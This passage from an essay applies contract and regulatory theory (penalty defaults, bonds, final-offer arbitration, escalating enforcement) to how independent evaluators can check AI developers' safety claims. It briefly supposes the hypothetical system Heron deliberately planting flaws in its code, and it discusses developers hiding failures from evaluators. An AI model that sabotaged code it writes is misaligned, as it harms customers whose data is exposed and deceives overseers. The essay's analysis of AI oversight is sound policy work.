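Some of the challengers had taken part in the negotiations. The Safe Buildings Alliance, which represented the asbestos industry, signed a limited statement of consensus on asbestos in schools, then sued the EPA over the rule and lost. The American Petroleum Institute sat on the committee for cleaner petrol. It went to court within ten days of the final rule's publication because the EPA planned to publish data on individual refiners that the industry wanted to keep confidential. These groups gave up little by agreeing, since they could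 still challenge the rules in court.

Other challengers had not taken part in the negotiations. One of them, a trade association for tank truck companies, objected that the petrol rule made its members liable for fuel that didn't meet the standard. Coglianese concludes that formal negotiation can even widen the range of possible conflicts.

Philip Harter, the lawyer who did most to develop negotiated rulemaking, called the findings "fundamentally flawed". He pointed out, for example, that a new law had delayed one of the negotiated rules. Coglianese answered that new laws delay ordinary rules too. He later wrote in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* (2001) that Harter had offered no credible evidence that negotiation produces better rules.

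Schuck and Kochevar (2014) raise a stronger objection in *Reg Neg Redux*. The EPA may have chosen to negotiate rules that would have been slow or controversial anyway, in which case negotiation could have helped even if the negotiated rules did no better than average. Coglianese had considered this and saw no sign that the negotiated rules were likely from the outset to take longer, but the doubt remains because nobody assigned rules to the two methods at random.

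In *Regulatory negotiation legitimacy benefit*, Freeman and Langbein think that the debate about regulatory negotiation has focused too much on time and lawsuits. They find that negotiation is better at producing information, helping participants learn and building trust. It also increases legitimacy, which they define as how acceptable a regulation is to the people who helped develop it. These benefits are real, but a developer and its evaluator can both be satisfied with a false safety claim.

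The legal scholar William Funk wrote that in negotiations over pollution from wood stoves, data and analysis became "merely chips to be used in the bargaining process". The EPA then justified the outcome to the public as if it had reasoned its way there. Schuck and Kochevar reply that a negotiated rule still has to go through public comment and can be challenged in court, where a judge should catch one that ignores the facts.

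That is a good defence of negotiated rulemaking, but private AI evaluations lack these protections. When an evaluator accepts a weaker test in exchange for better access, no judge reviews the deal and the public may never hear of it. The two sides can reasonably bargain over cost, timing and confidentiality, but they shouldn't bargain over what the evidence shows. Somebody outside the negotiation should be able to read the reasons for the final standard.

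Schuck and Kochevar think negotiated rulemaking is most valuable when an agency can easily identify the affected parties, those parties are likely to make concessions, and the ordinary process has become very slow. Frontier AI has few developers and few evaluators, so a committee of both could usefully draft common test protocols. But the people who would suffer from a weak protocol are much harder to include.

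### Missing evidence counts against the claim

A default rule determines what happens when the parties have not agreed on something or can't establish it. In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that courts should sometimes choose a default that the better-informed party dislikes. That party then has a reason to reveal what it knows, because it can't escape the default otherwise.

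The classic example of a legal rule that pushes a party to disclose what it knows is an English case from 1854, *Hadley v Baxendale*. A carrier was late in delivering a mill's broken crankshaft to the engineers who would make a new one, and the mill stood idle. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits because the carrier could not have foreseen them. A miller with an unusual amount at stake therefore has to tell the carrier in advance. The legal scholar Eric Posner has disputed whether contract law contains any rules of this kind, so the case is better as an illustration of the idea than as proof that courts follow it.

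An evaluation contract can adopt such a rule by requiring the evaluator to treat any agreed record the developer doesn't deliver on time as the worst result for the claim. Suppose the evaluator picks 300 pieces of Heron's code, and the company can't find review records for six of them. The company might otherwise report that people had reviewed all 294 pieces with records. Under the rule, the missing six count as unreviewed, which is 2% of the sample, so the claim that a human reviews every piece fails.

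The rule works whether or not the developer cares about the truth, as long as it wants the claim to pass and can produce the record. Unlike an adverse inference, the rule doesn't require the evaluator to judge why the developer is silent.

Under this default, Anthropic could not have counted the missing answer in its staff survey in its own favour. Training tasks its scan did not cover would have counted as suspect until the evaluator had examined some of them.

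Under this rule, an evaluator could demand records that it knows don't exist, so the parties should list the required records before the work starts and allow a new test to replace any record the developer loses by accident. The rule also makes it more tempting to forge a missing record, so the evaluator still has to check some records against the original systems.

### A bond or more tests

Two sides that disagree about the future can make the terms of their agreement depend on what happens. Max Bazerman and James Gillespie recommended these contingent agreements in *Betting on the Future* (1999), partly because they help expose a bluff. Somebody who believes a forecast should be willing to bet on it, so looking for a reason to refuse suggests that they don't believe it.

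Suppose Heron's owner now wants to sell Heron to other companies. It tells the evaluator that a serious failure in the first year is very unlikely. The owner and the evaluator define a serious failure as a flaw in Heron's code that exposes customers' data. The evaluator lets the owner either deposit a $100 million bond with a third party, which it loses if there is such a failure, or pay $5 million for extra testing.

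If the company believes the risk of failure is 1%, it expects to lose $1 million on the bond, so it will choose the bond over the tests. If it believes the risk is 10%, it expects to lose $10 million, so it will pay for the tests instead. Its choice therefore reveals something about its belief, even if the company would have lied when asked.

It doesn't reveal the belief exactly. The company is indifferent between the two options when:

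> believed risk of failure = cost of the extra testing ÷ size of the bond

In this case, a company that posts the bond shows only that it thinks the risk is below 5%, which is very weak support for a claim that the risk is one in a thousand. To support that claim, the bond would have to be $5 billion, or the alternative test would have to cost only $100,000.

Tying up the money can also distort the choice. If the company could have earned 4% on the money elsewhere, a one-year bond costs it another $4 million. Even a company that estimated the risk at 1% would then gain nothing by choosing the bond. The third party should therefore invest the money and pay the company the interest.

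The distortion is more serious if the extra tests could stop the sale. Suppose the sale is worth $500 million, and the tests would catch 80% of systems that are going to fail. A company that believes the risk is 10% now expects testing to cost $45 million, made up of the $5 million fee and $40 million for the 8% chance of losing the sale. It will prefer the bond, which has an expected cost of $10 million. Every other company will also prefer the bond, whatever risk it believes there is, so the evaluator can't learn anything about a company's beliefs from its choice. With a $1 billion bond, the evaluator could, because only companies that put the risk below about 0.8% would choose the bond.

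Bonds have other limits too:

- **The harm may be too large.** If a failure would cost other people $50 billion, a $100 million bond would cover 0.2% of it, and no bond can compensate people who have died. The bond is useful as evidence of what the company believes, but the company still has to meet the evidence standard.
- **Nobody may notice the failure.** If only one failure in ten comes to light, a company that believes the risk is 10% expects to lose just $1 million. It will choose the bond as readily as a company that believes the risk is 1% and expects every failure to come to light.
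- **The parties may disagree about whether a failure has happened.** If the bond covered only flaws that Heron planted deliberately, the company could blame an honest mistake. "A flaw in Heron's code exposed customers' data" is a better trigger because an investigator doesn't have to establish what Heron intended.

A bond also gives the company a new reason to hide failures. The contract could return half of it if the company reports a failure within three days. Reporting would cost the company $50 million, while hiding the failure would cost $100 million if somebody found out. The company would therefore gain by reporting only if the chance of discovery were above 50%. Raising the cost of discovered concealment to $250 million would lower that threshold to 20%.

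Coal mining shows why someone has to hold the money behind a promise to pay. Since 1977, American law has required mining companies to post bonds for restoring the land they dig up. Some states let large companies promise to pay instead of setting money aside, and several of these companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. An AI developer that has borrowed heavily could make a similar promise at little cost, because it would expect to pay only if it survived.

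The company also needs good reasons to believe its own forecast. A bond can expose a bluff, but an overconfident company will post one sincerely and may still be wrong.

### Final-offer arbitration

Final-offer arbitration, in which an arbitrator must pick one side's proposal unchanged, can settle disputes over both terms and redactions. It requires only that each side want to win, even if neither cares about the truth.

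How moderate the proposals are depends on how well the two sides can predict the arbitrator. Suppose the company that owns Heron wants the longest possible period before its claim is reassessed, and the evaluator wants the shortest. Both expect the arbitrator to have a preferred period, equally likely to be any length from four to eight months, and to pick the proposal closer to it. The evaluator will then propose four months and the company eight. If the company proposed twelve, it would be certain to lose, because any period under eight months is closer to four than to twelve. If it proposed six, it would win three times out of four, but the average outcome would fall from six months to five and a half.

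Ordinary arbitrators, by contrast, often split the difference, which encourages both sides to exaggerate. Published rulings or a technical standard would improve final-offer arbitration further. If both sides knew that the arbitrator would favor a figure between five and seven months, their proposals would move closer together, and they might settle without a hearing, as most baseball players who file for salary arbitration do.

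The arbitrator has to understand the subject and see the same evidence as the developer. A company that hides its worst test results can shift the arbitrator's view of what is reasonable and then win with a proposal that only looks moderate. Both proposals may also be bad, and the arbitrator can't write a third. The method therefore suits limited questions, such as sample size or a report's date, and shouldn't be used to decide whether a system is safe.

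### Escalating enforcement

John Scholz (1984) argued that a regulator should cooperate with a company at first, punish it if it cheats, and forgive it once it complies again. He modelled regulation as a repeated game in which each side does fairly well if the company makes an honest effort and the regulator is flexible, but each is tempted to take advantage of the other.

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite developed this into a pyramid of sanctions in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Most cases stay at the bottom, where the regulator uses persuasion. The regulator can then escalate to warnings, fines and criminal penalties, and at the top it revokes the company's licence. Persuasion works partly because everyone knows the regulator can go that far.

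An agreement with an AI developer could include a similar series of steps:

1. The evaluator asks a precise question and accepts a written answer.
2. If the answer is incomplete, it asks for the original records.
3. If the records contradict the answer, it runs unannounced tests and checks more of the developer's other statements.
4. If the developer obstructs these checks, the evaluator says so publicly.
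5. If that fails, a regulator restricts the system, or the developer suspends it under a commitment that somebody else can enforce.

Escalating in steps puts little burden on honest developers, because they rarely get past the second step. It also gives a developer that has made a mistake a reason to correct it early. Once the developer has done so, the evaluator should go back down the steps, since a developer that faces the harshest treatment whatever it does gains nothing by improving.

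Pollution fell substantially at Gujarat's dirtiest factories, which is consistent with this theory. But the Gujarat experiment changed how auditors worked rather than how the regulator escalated, so it supports the theory only indirectly.

Escalation works best when the two sides will deal with each other many times. Suppose lighter checks save a developer $3 million a year, and the evaluator would withdraw them for two years if it caught the developer hiding a fault. If the developer is certain to be caught, the $6 million loss would stop it from hiding a fault to save $5 million, but not to protect a release worth $500 million. For a release of that size, the developer has to face the most serious sanction from the start, and a private evaluator usually can't impose it.

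### Deadlines, future access and walking away

Every method that works against a developer that gains from a false claim needs leverage. An evaluator without legal powers can get it from the release date, from other evaluators, or from its willingness to leave.

Suppose the evaluator wants two more weeks of tests, and each week's delay would cost Heron's owner $10 million. If the release has to wait for the evaluator's report, the company will accept almost any reasonable request that avoids the delay. After the release, the evaluator has very little to offer. METR was in this position when it reviewed Anthropic's staff survey on Opus 4.6.

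Developers can use deadlines too. A company that delivers thousands of pages two days before the release may hope that the evaluator will approve them without a careful review. The contract can prevent this by giving the evaluator three weeks from the day the last agreed record arrives, so late delivery delays the company's own release. This works only if a law, a customer or the company's board requires the release to wait for the evaluation.

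An evaluator's need for future access weakens its negotiating position. It can reduce this dependence by working with several developers. It can also make a promise that would be embarrassing to break. For example, it can announce before the project that it will leave if the company refuses private interviews. Its staff then don't have to decide under pressure whether a refusal is serious enough to justify leaving, and the company knows the consequence of refusing in advance.

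Common terms among evaluators can help even more. Suppose five evaluators could do the work, and each has an 80% chance of insisting on private interviews. If they decide independently, the chance that all five insist is 33%, so the developer can probably find one that doesn't. A published minimum standard, such as the AI Evaluator Forum's, makes it easier for each evaluator to refuse weaker terms and easier for the public to notice one that accepted less.

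Evaluators that compete for business need to be careful about how they coordinate. In 1990 the US Supreme Court ruled against a group of lawyers who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the government raised their fees. A shared standard for sound evaluations is much easier to defend than a joint boycott or a price agreement, provided each organisation decides separately whether to follow it.

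An evaluator that walks away puts pressure on a developer only if people learn why. If it says only that "we could not agree on terms", people could think it wanted more money. Customers and regulators will know what to ask next if it gives a specific reason, such as "the company would not let us plant flaws without warning its reviewers". The evaluator needs a contractual right to disclose its reason, and it should use that right sparingly, because people will stop paying attention to an evaluator that leaves every project in protest.

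A regulator can make these private negotiations work better by announcing what it will do if they fail. Harter wanted agencies to do this in negotiated rulemaking. According to *In Memory of Phil Harter* (2023), an agency's negotiator could make clear the "default option" the parties would face without an agreement.

The EPA's negotiations over a coal-fired power plant near the Grand Canyon show how this can work. The EPA had proposed a 70% cut in sulphur emissions, averaged over 30 days, at an estimated cost of $2 billion. The plant's owners disliked the cost, and environmental groups wanted a 90% cut averaged over three hours. Coglianese explains that both sides had a reason to look for something better than the EPA's proposal. After two months of intense talks, they agreed on a 90% cut averaged over a year. Irrigation districts that bought electricity from the plant had not taken part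 in the talks. They sued, but the court upheld the rule.

The European Commission could announce that if a developer and its evaluator have not agreed on a protocol by a set date, the AI Office will consider running its own test of the model. A developer that expected the AI Office's test to be harder or slower would have a good reason to agree on a fair protocol with its evaluator.

### Choosing an approach

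The right approach depends on whether a false claim would hurt the developer and on how the evaluator, or a regulator backing it, could respond to one.

| The developer's position | Power available | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| It would clearly lose if a false claim passed | Little or none | Bargain over interests and find the facts jointly |
| It sincerely disagrees about what the evidence means | Both sides accept an arbiter with direct access | Adversarial collaboration, with predictions recorded first |
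| It may gain from a false claim | A regulator can stop the release | Missing evidence counts against the claim, followed by escalating enforcement |
| It may gain from a false claim | It needs the evaluator's report by a certain date | The same default, with a bond if failures are easy to detect, and final-offer arbitration for disputed terms |
| It may gain from a false claim | It can easily replace the evaluator | Common terms first; otherwise decline and explain why |
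| It may gain from a false claim, and a failure could be catastrophic or go unnoticed | Any | No bond as a substitute for evidence; if nobody can stop the release, publish the refusal and test whatever is public |

An evaluator that doesn't know whether the developer would gain from a false claim should assume that it may. If that assumption is wrong, an honest developer has to keep better records and undergo a few unannounced tests, whereas wrongly assuming good faith may help an unsafe system pass.

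The evaluator can do this without being hostile. It can apply the same default rule to every developer, so that no company has to take the rule as an accusation. It can also still bargain over interests when the dispute is about customers' names or staff time. Heron's evaluator could begin by asking the company to accept that missing review records count as missing reviews. A company that reviews every piece of code loses almost nothing by agreeing. If the company refuses, the evaluator should ask to see the code that went into use last week before discussing anything else.
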